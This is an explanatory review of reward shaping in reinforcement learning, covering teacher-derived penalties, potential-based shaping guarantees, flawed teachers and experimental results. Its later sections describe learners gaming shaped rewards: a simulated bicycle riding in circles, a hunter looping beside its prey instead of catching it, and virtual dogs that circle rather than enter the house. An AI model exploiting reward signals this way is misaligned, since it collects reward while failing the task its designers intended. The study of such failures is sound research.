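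A perfect teacher's proportional penalty also preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. The proportional penalty uses all three, and it needs S′-redistribution because the formula above holds on average over the prey's moves, not on each step.

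The fixed penalties keep the best policy on top but can change the order of the policies below it. Suppose one hunter wastes three moves by bumping into walls and loses 3 points, while another steps away from a motionless prey twice and loses 4, so the first hunter is better. An any-deviation penalty of 10 per deviation raises their total losses to 33 and 24, which reverses the order. The proportional penalty raises them to 33 and 44, which preserves it. The order matters whenever training stops before the learner reaches the optimum, because the learner then ends up with one of the lower-ranked policies.

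Wiewiora's equivalence also explains why the proportional penalty can speed up learning. If the prey is again motionless and the teacher exact, the formula holds on every step. Dividing all values by 1 + C doesn't change which entry in a row is highest, so a penalised learner that starts from a table of zeros takes the same greedy and ε-greedy decisions as an unpenalised one whose entries for each state s start at C/(1 + C) times V*(s). With C = 10 and V* = −3, every entry in the row starts at about −2.7. All four moves from a state start with the same value, but the states they lead to start with different values, so the first update already separates a good move from a bad one.

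Now let the teacher be imperfect. Dividing the formula by 1 + C and dropping the potential leaves the reward that the learner in effect maximises:

r + [C/(1 + C)] δ(s,a)

This is a weighted average of the true reward r, with weight 1/(1 + C), and r + δ, with weight C/(1 + C). The teacher's table would be exactly right if the reward were r + δ, because adding δ to r turns the definition of δ into the Bellman equation for Q_T. The two rewards count equally at C = 1, and r + δ has weight 10/11 at Reid's C = 10. As C grows further, the optimal policy becomes the teacher's greedy policy, which always takes the action the teacher rates highest.

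A bound on the damage follows. The extra term changes any policy's value by at most C/(1 + C) × max|δ| / (1 − γ). In the worst case it lowers the value of the truly best policy by that amount and raises that of a worse policy by the same amount. The learner's final policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

2C·max|δ| / ((1 + C)(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and residuals of at most 0.1, the bound is 1 point for C = 1, about 1.8 for C = 10, and never more than 2. Raising C above 10 therefore makes little difference to the worst case. Errors that are the same everywhere matter less than the bound suggests. In a task that never ends, a teacher that overrates every move by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward, which doesn't mislead the learner.

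The bound is no use for Reid's own experiment, where γ was 1 and the denominator is zero.

### The price of a shortcut

The any-deviation penalty doesn't split up in this way, because its size is fixed at C and has nothing to do with δ.

Suppose a learner loses one point for each door it passes through in a building of connected rooms. The teacher's route to the exit has 8 doors. A shorter route has 5, but the teacher mistakenly rates the first door below its favourite, so going through it adds a penalty of C. The teacher approves of every move after that. The teacher's route returns −8 and the shortcut returns −5 − C, so the learner takes the shortcut only if C is below 3. With C = 10 it takes the teacher's route, and further training makes it more certain to do so. In general, a shortcut is worth taking only if it saves more than C points for each disfavoured move it needs.

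The proportional penalty grows with the gap between the teacher's Q-values for its top-rated door and the door the learner takes. If the teacher's Q is −8 for its top-rated door and −8.1 for the other, the penalty at C = 10 is 1. The shortcut returns −6 and the learner takes it. If the other door's Q is −9, the penalty is 10, and the learner stays on the long route, as it would under the any-deviation penalty. The worst-action penalty applies only if the shortcut starts with the lowest-rated door in the room. Most shortcuts therefore avoid it in a room with four doors, but in a room with two doors it is the same as the any-deviation penalty.

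There is, however, a floor under all three schedules, and it holds for γ = 1 as well. A learner that copies the teacher's top-rated moves never pays a penalty, so the teacher's policy scores the same under r′ as under r. The best policy under r′ scores at least as much as that. Taking its penalties away can only raise its score. So the best policy under the shaped reward does at least as well at the real task as the teacher's greedy policy. (For the worst-action penalty this assumes that the program skips rows whose values are all equal.)

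This floor means that the limiting bound of 2·max|δ|/(1 − γ) also applies to the fixed penalties, since the teacher's greedy policy can lose at most that much. The proportional penalty at C = 10 is hardly better in the worst case, but it lets the learner take shortcuts that the teacher rates as only slightly bad.

Doing at least as well as the teacher is a weak guarantee if the teacher is poor. A half-trained hunter, for example, may walk back and forth between two squares forever. The guarantee also applies only to the policy the learner ends with. Bonuses give no such guarantee, because taking a bonus away lowers a policy's score.

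### Where the guarantee breaks in practice

When an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) remains in the telescoping sum. If the final state's potential isn't zero, this term gives the learner a reason to prefer some endings to others. Grześ gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the step into the first is worth 1,000γ and the step into the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the learner picks the wrong ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

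Grześ earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero. That doesn't help, because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same way. The potential itself has to be zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. In games with several learners, the leftover term can create a new equilibrium, a set of policies in which no learner gains by changing only its own policy.

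A teacher's V is zero at a true ending, so the proportional penalty automatically meets this condition when the hunter catches the prey. If a time limit ends the episode first, the term C·γ^N·M(s_N) remains and favours hunters that finish close to the prey. This is harmless and perhaps useful in the hunter's game, but in a task with a real deadline it rewards the learner for almost completing the task.

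Setting the final potential to zero can mislead early learning, because the last step subtracts whatever potential the learner has built up. Müller and Kudenko show that in a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, early updates favour reaching the goal only if the potential varies by no more than 1. V* stays within that range. If a designer multiplies it by 10 to strengthen the guidance, the step into the goal from an adjacent state earns 1 − 10 = −9. The optimal policy is still the same, but a learner whose value estimates start at zero first learns to avoid the goal.

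The condition on endings also explains why a constant bonus encourages the hunter to leave the prey free. Adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ), as Müller and Kudenko observe, so it leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends. For a bonus of 2.5 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −25. Potential-based shaping would give the hunter a reward of 25 for the catch to make up for the later bonuses it gives up, but a plain bonus doesn't include this compensation.

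Discounting causes a different kind of error. The γ in the shaping formula has to be the learner's own, and Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out. The value-difference reward of Czarnecki and colleagues has no γ in it, for instance. If the learner uses γ = 0.99, then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The term in brackets is proper shaping, and the rest is an ordinary reward for being in states of high potential. A state with Φ = 100 gives the learner 1 point for each step it stays there, for a discounted total of 100 if it never leaves. Skalse and Abate proved that shaping with one discount factor can change the optimal policy under any other, except in tasks where actions don't affect what happens next.

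The teacher's own discount factor is another matter. It makes no difference to the value-difference reward, because any function at all can serve as Φ. For the proportional penalty it does make a difference. If a flawless teacher trained with γ_T and the learner uses γ, the residual is

δ(s,a) = (γ_T − γ) E[ M(s′) ]

With γ_T = 0.9 the hunter's values lie between −10 and 0, so for a learner with γ = 0.99 the residual can reach 0.9. The bound is then about 164 points, which guarantees nothing because no hunter can lose more than 100. The floor is more helpful here. If the prey stands still, both discount factors favour the shortest route, so the learner still takes one. In a task with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, a short-sighted teacher would go for the small one, and a high enough C would make the learner do the same.

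Skalse and Abate expected nearly equal discount factors to give similar optimal policies, but left the question open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines this question for the related problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and shows that even a mild error in the discount factor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a reason not to assume that discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 are close enough to give similar optimal policies.

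With the look-ahead advice in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003), the learner has to add Φ(s,a) back when it chooses an action. This is because the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s_0,a_0) instead of −Φ(s_0), and the learner chooses the first action but not the starting state. Each action's value in a state therefore shifts by a different amount, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

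Leaving the correction out can waste the advice or, worse, steer the learner to the wrong action. Suppose a designer doubles an exact teacher's table, so that Φ = 2Q*. For a learner that follows the best policy, the row of −3, −3, −4 and −5 becomes 3, 3, 4 and 5. The step away from the prey, which had the lowest value, now has the highest. Adding back the values of Φ (−6, −6, −8 and −10) restores the original row. The correction is easy to overlook in code that treats the shaped reward as a drop-in replacement for the original. A later scheme for turning arbitrary advice into potentials of this kind failed to keep the optimal policy unchanged.

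## How does the learner behave with a good teacher, and with a poor one?

A teacher's judgements usually speed up early learning. If the teacher is flawed, the learner often stops improving near the teacher's level, and sometimes below what it would have reached alone. How much a flawed teacher limits the learner depends on the form of the shaping reward, and even on the initial values in the learner's table.

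### Reid's three learners

Reid tested the three penalties under conditions that suited the teacher. The learner played the same hunter's game as the teacher, with the same algorithm and settings, and C was 10. Reid plotted each learner alongside plain Q-learning.

With the any-deviation penalty, the learner improved much faster at first, but it levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes, and plain Q-learning had overtaken it by the end. Reid's explanation is that the teacher kept penalising small departures from its own policy, some of which may have been improvements.

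The worst-action penalty gave a smaller speed-up and no such plateau. Reid reports that the learner with this penalty did better than the teacher at every episode, presumably comparing the two at the same point in training.

Reid's description of the proportional penalty is harder to interpret, because Reid says only that the learner's curve stayed below the teacher's throughout. The learner almost certainly did better. A lower curve is an improvement if the plot counts steps until the catch, and Reid introduces the result as similar to the worst-action one. Further on, Reid also reports that this penalty did no harm late in training.

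The any-deviation plateau is lower than the teacher's mistakes alone would suggest. As derived earlier, the best policy under this penalty does at least as well as always taking the teacher's top-rated move, and the teacher was a plain Q-learner trained for 20,000 episodes. One possible reason for the low plateau is that Reid froze the teacher's table. A Q-learner that is still training lowers a move's value whenever the move turns out badly, so it soon tries something else, but in a frozen table the same bad move stays top-rated every time the learner returns to that state.

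The table may well have contained many bad entries. Reid doesn't give the size of the grid, but on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 steps per episode, 20,000 episodes would produce 400,000 updates, or about ten for each of the 39,600 entries. Ten updates with a step size of 0.1 move an entry only about 65% of the way to a fixed target.

This still doesn't explain why the proportional penalty did so well. At C = 10 the teacher's errors have ten elevenths of their full weight, so the best policy under that penalty should also be close to the teacher's. If those errors caused the first plateau, the proportional penalty should have produced one too. Perhaps the learners were still far from their best policies when training stopped, so the curves mostly show how fast they learned. The difference could also be partly chance, since Reid doesn't report how many runs each curve averages.

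### A larger penalty weight

Reid also varied C. With the any-deviation penalty, learners with a larger C did better until about episode 15,000 and worse after that. With the other two penalties, a larger C sped up learning without visibly hurting later performance. Reid guesses that once the hunter is competent, it rarely makes the worst of the four moves, and the gap between its move and the teacher's top-rated one is usually small, so both penalties fade on their own.

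Reid's text and captions give different penalties for the same plots. The text attributes the crossover to the worst-action penalty, but the caption of that plot names the any-deviation penalty. The captions are almost certainly right. Reid explains the lack of harm in the other plot by the rarity of worst moves, which makes sense only for the worst-action penalty. The crossover also fits the plateau that the any-deviation learner had already shown at C = 10.

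The earlier arithmetic of shortcuts also predicts a crossover, since a larger C rules out more improvements. The best C therefore depends on how long training will last. A high value would be better if training is limited to 5,000 episodes, and a low value or none would be better if it can run for 20,000.

Reid considered the worst-action penalty the most useful of the three. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small game and Reid gives the results only as curves, without final scores. Reid presents most of the explanations as conjecture, and no follow-up run tested them.

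### A teacher that is wrong in a quarter of its states

Czarnecki and colleagues studied flawed teachers on a larger scale, in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. The learner started in the centre. About a tenth of the squares were walls, another tenth carried a one-point penalty, and a few ended the episode with a reward between −10 and +10. The teacher was a Q-learner that always took its top-rated move. The researchers damaged it by changing its preferred move at random in 25% of the states it visited.

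Learners that only copied the teacher levelled off at about 2 to 4 points. Their scores rose at first because a rough copy of the teacher was useful, then declined as the copy became exact and included every wrong move. Adding the environment reward raised the plateau to about 6.5 points.

The best method, at about 7 points, was value gating, in which the learner copies the teacher only in states where the teacher's value function is higher than its own. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that with exact value functions, a learner trained this way ends up at least as good as its teacher. They had good value estimates for the damaged teacher because they used 100 sampled runs of its actual behaviour. If the teacher's value function were too high, the learner would keep copying the teacher in states where the learner was already better.

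Most of these methods add a term to the training loss, rather than to the reward, that pushes the learner's action probabilities toward the teacher's. This is called policy distillation. One variant instead uses a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to the learner's action. This reward is 0 for an action the teacher is certain to take and strongly negative for one it would almost never take. With a nearly deterministic teacher, this reward is close to an any-deviation penalty with a very large C.

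When Czarnecki and colleagues added actions that did nothing, up to about 4,000 in total, learning from the reward variant slowed drastically, while the loss-based methods still worked well. A reward gives information only about the action the learner took, whereas the loss compares the probabilities of all the actions at once. This weakness could not show up in Reid's game, which had only four moves.

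But putting the teacher's judgement in the reward also has an advantage, which Czarnecki and colleagues demonstrated with a two-step game. The learner first chooses one of two rooms and then goes left or right. It can't tell the rooms apart, but the teacher can. Left earns more in both rooms, and in the second room the teacher pushes for right. A learner that combines the environment reward with a copying loss never settles:

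1. While it mostly goes left, the second room earns more, so it goes there more often.
2. In that room the teacher pushes it toward right.
3. Going right makes the second room the worse of the two, so the learner moves to the first.
4. There the teacher doesn't push, the learner drifts back to left, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle stops if the learner also loses reward for disagreeing with the teacher on the following step, because it then takes into account that entering the second room leads to a disagreement. A penalty in the reward does this automatically, since the learner plans ahead to avoid penalties. To keep this benefit in games with many actions, Czarnecki and colleagues put the immediate disagreement, averaged over all actions, in the loss and only the later disagreements in the reward.

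They also tested who should choose the moves during teaching. When the learner chose, it reached the teacher's score in about a third of the steps it needed when the teacher chose, and about a tenth of those it needed when the moves were random. A deterministic teacher visits few states, so a learner that only follows the teacher's moves never learns what to do after its own mistakes. Reid's penalties avoid this problem because they always apply to the learner's own moves.

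### The corridor

Czarnecki and colleagues separately tested the value-difference reward, r + V_T(s′) − V_T(s), in a corridor of 11 squares. The learner starts in the middle, with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left. They used an optimal teacher that always goes right and an adversarial one that always goes left.

With the optimal teacher, the copying methods reached the best score very quickly. The value-difference reward was much slower, but faster than learning without a teacher. With the adversarial teacher, all the copying methods failed, as did a method that replaced the learner's estimate of future reward with the teacher's. Of the methods that used the teacher, only the value-difference reward still led to the right end.

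It taught slowly because a wrong step in this corridor does almost no harm. Without discounting, an optimal teacher's V is 1 on every square between the ends, since the agent can always turn round and collect the +1. A step in either direction leaves V unchanged and earns 0. Arriving at the right end also earns 0, because the +1 cancels the drop in V. Only the step onto the left end earns a different reward, −2, so the learner gets no guidance until it makes that mistake.

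Czarnecki and colleagues generally used γ = 0.99, which helps a little. V in the middle is then 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. With the discount factor in the shaping term, a step right earns 0 and a step left earns 0.99⁶ − 0.99⁴, or about −0.02. Without it, as in their printed formula, the two steps earn about +0.01 and −0.01. The difference is about 0.02 either way. In the hunter's game the difference is 2, a hundred times as large, because the learner loses a point with every step. A value-difference reward therefore guides the learner strongly where delay is heavily penalized and only weakly where all the reward comes at the end.

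Czarnecki and colleagues' Proposition 4, on optimal teachers, contains the error noted earlier because its proof assumes that V stays constant along an optimal path. This assumption is false wherever the path collects a reward. The practical conclusion that deviations earn less than optimal steps still holds.

The result with the adversarial teacher is less impressive than it seems. Czarnecki and colleagues write that they gave this teacher the good teacher's value function. If so, the shaping reward was the same in both experiments, and only the methods that used the teacher's policy had anything bad to learn from. But they also call the value function adversarial, so the formula may contain a mistake. Either way, policy invariance already guarantees that the best policy stays the same, so the experiment could only add information about learning speed.

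They also argue that a teacher following the worst possible policy would penalise everything except the worst action. This is true only if the teacher's values are also wrong. Under an accurate value function for the worst policy, every other action is at least as good, because departing from that policy cannot make things worse. If a teacher always goes left in the corridor and its values are accurate, V in the middle is about −0.961. A step right then earns the learner about +0.02, which encourages the better action.

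Sun and colleagues rely on the general form of this result, which is that a policy that always picks the best action according to an expert's accurate value function does at least as well as the expert. So a teacher that behaves badly but evaluates its behaviour correctly can still be useful, as long as the learner uses its values instead of copying its actions. The harm comes from errors in the values. Sun and colleagues construct a case where the teacher's Q is close to the optimal one everywhere but ranks the actions in the wrong order, so a learner that looks only one step ahead makes a mistake each time.

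### Teachers from an easier task

A teacher often comes from a different task, so even a well-trained one fits the learner imperfectly. Brys and colleagues studied this in 2015 with three pairs of tasks. In the first, the teacher learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and the learner had a version of the task with one more dimension. In the second, the learner had to balance a pole ten times as heavy as the teacher's. In the third, the teacher played Super Mario without enemies, and the learner played the same level with them. They stopped each teacher's training either early or late and averaged the results over 100 trials.

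They compared shaping with probabilistic policy reuse, in which the learner takes the teacher's action with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% after each episode (5% in Mario).

| Task | Teacher stopped early | Teacher stopped late |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Shaping beat learning alone; policy reuse did worse than learning alone | Policy reuse started far ahead, then dropped before recovering; shaping improved steadily |
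| Heavy pole | Both helped, shaping much more | Policy reuse led; shaping caught up after about 600 episodes |
| Mario | Both helped about equally | Policy reuse started far ahead; shaping reached the best final scores |

Shaping never did worse than learning alone, even with the early teachers. Brys and colleagues suggest that this is because a shaped reward always mixes the teacher's advice with the new task's own reward, whereas policy reuse follows one or the other at any moment. But shaping starts slowly, because the learner is rewarded only after it acts, so the teacher's knowledge has no effect on its first attempt in a state.

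The drop in the car task came more from the reward than from the teacher. The learner loses a point at every step, so following the teacher lowers the learner's value estimates for the teacher's moves, except close to the goal. Once the learner starts to choose for itself, those moves look worse than ones it has never tried.

Brys and colleagues found their learners to be robust in experiments, but this robustness isn't guaranteed. They expected shaping to leave the best policy unchanged because their scheme converts any extra reward into a changing potential, but the scheme doesn't preserve the best policy. The Mario result also needs care. Brys and colleagues say shaping could reach better final policies than learning alone because the learner saw only a few features of the game.

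### The same potential can help or hurt

A learner can also fail with a perfect teacher. Müller and Kudenko's learners had an optimal V but failed to converge when their tables started at the wrong values. The researchers worked out why and proposed a correction.

If every entry in the table starts at Q₀, an action's entry first moves toward r′ + γQ₀ when the learner tries it, where r′ is the shaped reward. The entry rises only if r′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. The shaped reward should be above this threshold for good moves and below it for bad ones. If each step has a reward of −1 and the table starts at zero, a potential that rises by only 0.5 per good step leaves all shaped rewards negative. Every move the learner tries, even the best one, then looks worse than the moves it hasn't tried.

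The correction is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode, with

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where r is the usual reward per step. This raises the reward of every ordinary step by b and leaves the potential's preferences between states as they were. With r = −1, Q₀ = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 1 and the constant is −20.

Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid world, with a potential based on the true distance to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, learners found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched their starting values. When learners lost a point at each step, the matching shift was again the only one that helped, but some of the five runs never converged. The final state's potential must stay at zero, so a shift of −20 adds 20 points to the last step of any episode, including one that runs out of time. Some learners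 kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out.

The pattern also appeared with neural networks. In the standard pole-balancing task, the learner gains a point each step and the formula calls for a b near −1. Learners with b at or below zero learned faster than unshaped ones, while those with a positive b scored close to zero. In the standard car task, where the learner loses a point each step, b = 1 worked best, and b = 0 was the only other value that solved the task reliably. So when shaping with a teacher's V fails, the cause may not be the teacher, since the same V with a constant added might have worked.

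### A learner as its own teacher

Some of the benefit of shaping may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the learner's own current value estimate as the potential, Φ(s) = ηV(s), where η sets the strength of the shaping. Implementing this requires changing one line of code.

They proved that a learner with a table converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Its values settle at

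Q(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − [η/(1 + η)] V*(s)

where Q* and V* are the optimal values of the original task. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. The potential keeps changing during training, and the researchers proved that no fixed potential produces the same updates.

In a seven-by-seven grid world, the best setting reduced the number of updates needed to converge by about 20%. The method improved the score by more than 10% in 21 of 40 Atari games, and by more than 100% in 5 of those, but it made performance worse in 6 games. The Atari results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of six values of η for each game, with only five runs per value.

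The proof also doesn't cover the settings that worked best. For γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005, but the best overall value in Atari was around 2. Adamczyk and colleagues offer a possible reason for the speed-up. In the simplest form of value learning, their method is equivalent to multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same factor, so η = 2 would triple the step size. They caution that their Atari learner's updates were more complicated than this.

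Adamczyk and colleagues also found that the potential worked far better when they computed it from the network that was changing fastest than from a slowly updated copy, which they had expected to help. This conflicts with *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, which uses such a copy as a precaution.

Shaping a learner's reward with its own values would be a good control for experiments with teachers, but no one seems to have used it as one. If that learner improves nearly as much as one shaped by a teacher's values, the teacher has contributed little.

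### Why a fast start can lead to a low ceiling

A penalty speeds up learning by steering the learner away from some actions, which also keeps it from finding out whether the teacher was right about them. In the earlier hunter's game example, after one try, a disfavoured move is at −1.1 and the approved move is at −0.1.

The learner now repeats the approved move. As long as the next state has an untried move with value 0, the approved move's value falls toward −1 and never reaches −1.1. The learner returns to the other moves only through random exploration, or after the negative rewards of later steps have propagated back to this state. Without the penalty, all four moves would have had the same value after one try each, and the learner would have kept choosing them about equally often.

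If the teacher is right, the learner avoids many wasted steps. If the teacher is wrong, the learner has little data on the better move, and the penalty makes that move look bad even in the data it has. Random exploration can eventually supply the missing data, but it can't remove the penalty, which stays in the reward for as long as the teacher keeps scoring.

Even advice that looks harmless can make learning worse. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game with no threats in which the researchers told the learner to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and learning became significantly worse. Such imperfect advice could do harm even when combined with reward shaping. The researchers concluded that giving no advice is often better in simple environments.

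When the teacher affects only the start of training, its quality tends not to limit the learner's final performance. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) reports an experiment in which learners began from hand-written advice of varying quality, modelled on advice from language models. In two of the three tasks, learners with good and bad advice reached similar scores within a million steps, so the quality of the advice mattered mainly early on. This matches the result for fixed potentials, which act like starting values that later experience can overwrite.

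Another option is to withdraw the teacher during training. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 34 tasks. The learner and teacher take turns controlling the agent for short blocks of steps, and the teacher's share of the blocks is adjusted during training based on whose blocks earn more reward. The learners matched or exceeded the final scores of learners trained without a teacher, and weaker teachers were withdrawn sooner.

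The researchers had to add a small penalty for each block that the teacher played. Without it, the teacher's share would have stopped shrinking as soon as the learner was as good as the teacher, and the learner might never have acted alone. Reid's any-deviation penalty has a worse version of this problem, because C stays at 10 even after the learner becomes better than its teacher.

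## How can a learner earn shaping reward without doing the task?

Even with an accurate teacher, a learner may never finish the task if the shaping reward creates a positive reward cycle, a loop of states and actions that returns to its start with a net gain in reward. A learner that finds such a loop can repeat it until the episode ends, and finishing the task would only stop it from collecting more reward. A plain bonus for good moves can create these loops, both in grid worlds and in language models that repeat a phrase. Potential-based shaping can't, because, as Wiewiora (2003) notes, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from it.

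### The bicycle that rode in circles

The first well-known case involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal.

The program described in Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), could learn to balance without any shaping. It received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

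A distant goal is harder to learn from because a beginner almost never reaches it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore gave their bicycle-riding learner an added reward for progress toward the goal. But as the course notes *Reward Shaping* explain, riding away from the goal brought no penalty. The learner could collect the reward repeatedly by approaching the goal, turning away and approaching again, so it learned to ride in circles.

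Suppose a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. If it rides in a circle 30 metres across, it gets about 30 metres closer on one half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half, so it earns about 30 points a lap. After 34 laps, or 3.2 kilometres, it has earned more than the direct ride would, and it can keep circling for more. If the reward also subtracted 1 point for each metre the bicycle moved away from the goal, every lap would earn zero.

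### Reid's bonus for good moves

Reid had the same problem with the hunter. In one run, Reid kept the worst-action penalty and added a bonus for taking the teacher's top-rated move. Learning slowed severely and may never have converged. Reid guessed that the hunter had learned to ignore the prey and return to states where it had once happened to choose the top-rated move.

Reid doesn't describe a test of this guess, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose the prey stands still three squares east of the hunter on open ground. Reid doesn't give the size of the bonus, so assume it is 10, the same as the penalty.

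East is the top-rated move. North, south and west are equally bad, each with a Q of −4. A program that flags only the first of several tied moves will flag south, because down comes first in Reid's numbering. The hunter can then do this:

1. Step north. The program doesn't flag the move, so the hunter receives only the usual −1.
2. Step back south. The prey is now to the south-east, so south is a top-rated move, and the hunter receives −1 + 10 = 9.

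After two steps the hunter is back where it started with a gain of 8 points.

The loop is most damaging when the hunter is right next to the prey. Catching the prey from there earns 0 from the game and 10 from the bonus. But if the hunter first steps north and back, it earns 8 points and can still catch the prey for 10. Each further detour earns another 8, so with γ = 1, as in Reid's experiment, the value of looping has no upper limit.

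Discounting favors the direct route, because the learner collects the bonuses early. Going straight to the prey returns 9 + 9γ + 10γ², and looping forever returns (9γ − 1)/(1 − γ²).

| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the prey | 25.2 | 16.0 |
| Loop from the start | 37.4 | 4.7 |
| Walk up to the prey, then loop beside it | 47.4 | 14.7 |
| Loop from the start, with every bad move flagged | −15.3 | −8.7 |

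At γ = 0.9, the best of these policies is to walk up to the prey and never catch it, which looks like competent hunting until the last step. At γ = 0.5, the best is to go straight to the prey. The best policy switches at a γ of about 0.69. Most of the experiments described so far used values well above that.

In the last row of the table, the program flags all three bad moves instead of one. The step north now loses 11 points and the step back still earns 9, so each round loses 2 points. Longer loops lose points for the same reason. As long as the prey stands still, a hunter that returns to its starting square has taken as many steps away from the prey as toward it, so the bonuses and penalties cancel and only the deduction for each step remains.

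When the prey moves, as it does in the real game, equal bonuses and penalties are not quite enough to prevent profitable loops. Suppose the hunter is next to the prey, on open ground, and steps straight back for −11. Three of the prey's four possible moves now take it further away. The hunter can chase it with top-rated moves, which earn 9 each, and needs an average of 1⅔ moves to be next to the prey again. The chase earns an average of 15 points, so with γ = 1 each round gains 4 on average. A penalty above 14 or a γ of 0.9 would make this loop unprofitable.

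### People also create reward cycles

Rewarding each step in the right direction is a natural way to teach. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people who teach this way create positive reward cycles.

Participants trained virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right, going up the left side and across the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move on the grid. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

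The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop in which the dog follows the path for three steps, stops just short of the house, and cuts back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. A dog trying to maximize reward could keep repeating the loop and never enter the house.

Most participants seemed to expect a dog to add up its rewards in this way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), report that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. A repeat with 80 people tested whether shocks and treats might work differently from words. Of the 40 people using a scale with only physical responses, 36 created at least one positive cycle, as did 35 of the 40 using a scale with only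 verbal responses.

Many of these people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. A second group of about the same size judged the tile instead of the move, and rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it walked away from the house. This allows a simpler loop, in which the dog walks back and forth between two path tiles and receives a reward for every step.

A teacher who watches one dog improve might phase out the rewards, so the second experiment had 37 people train a single dog for eight days. The researchers fixed the dog's progress in advance so that it made no mistakes on days six and seven and walked the six-step loop on day eight. The total reward for the loop was still positive for 24 of the 37 people, and the average total was +0.67.

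People did phase out the rewards when they had more time. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total reward for the loop was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that some of the problem goes away if the teacher is patient enough. However, Ho and colleagues tested only one loop at this stage, and they point out that people were still rewarding the correct steps along the path, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

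### When the learner exploits the rewards

In those two experiments the dogs didn't respond to the feedback, so no teacher saw a dog exploit it. The third experiment in the 2019 paper used real learning algorithms. It had three versions with 180 people each, and each person trained one of six learners for ten days of up to ten steps each.

Four of the learners maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and two had a map of the grid and could plan ahead. The remaining two treated a reward as evidence that the move was correct, and used it to work out what the teacher wanted.

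All six kinds learned to stay on the path, but people could reliably teach the whole task only to the learners that treated rewards as evidence. The others tended to stay on the path collecting rewards instead of entering the house. The results were similar when the researchers removed the learners' random exploration, and when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

Learners that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. The teachers didn't adapt to this. They cut their rewards for steps along the path no faster for learners that exploited those rewards than for other learners, and in the first version they gave the planning learners slightly more.

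In simulations, all six kinds of learner learned the task from a fixed program that punished entering the garden or walking backward and rewarded only arriving at the house, so the task was not too hard for them. People could have used the same strategy but mostly didn't.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A teacher gives the dog a treat for a step along the path to tell it that the step was right, and expects it to understand this and go on to the house. A learner that maximises reward instead tries to collect the treat as often as possible.

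This explanation also fits Reid's bonus. The teacher's Q identified the right move, and the program turned that into points the hunter could collect repeatedly. Knox and Stone's discount factor of zero for human feedback would prevent this, but Ho and colleagues note that such a learner is worse at applying what it has learned to later actions.

The loops were easier to create here than in the hunter's game. The dogs' only reward came from the teacher, and they lost nothing by taking extra steps, so any net gain made a loop worthwhile. A penalty of 0.2 per step would have cancelled the average gain of 1.20.

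### What can go wrong with penalties alone

A designer can avoid these loops by using only penalties, since a penalty can only lower the total reward around a loop. If every step already gives a negative reward, as in the hunter's game, no loop can have a positive total.

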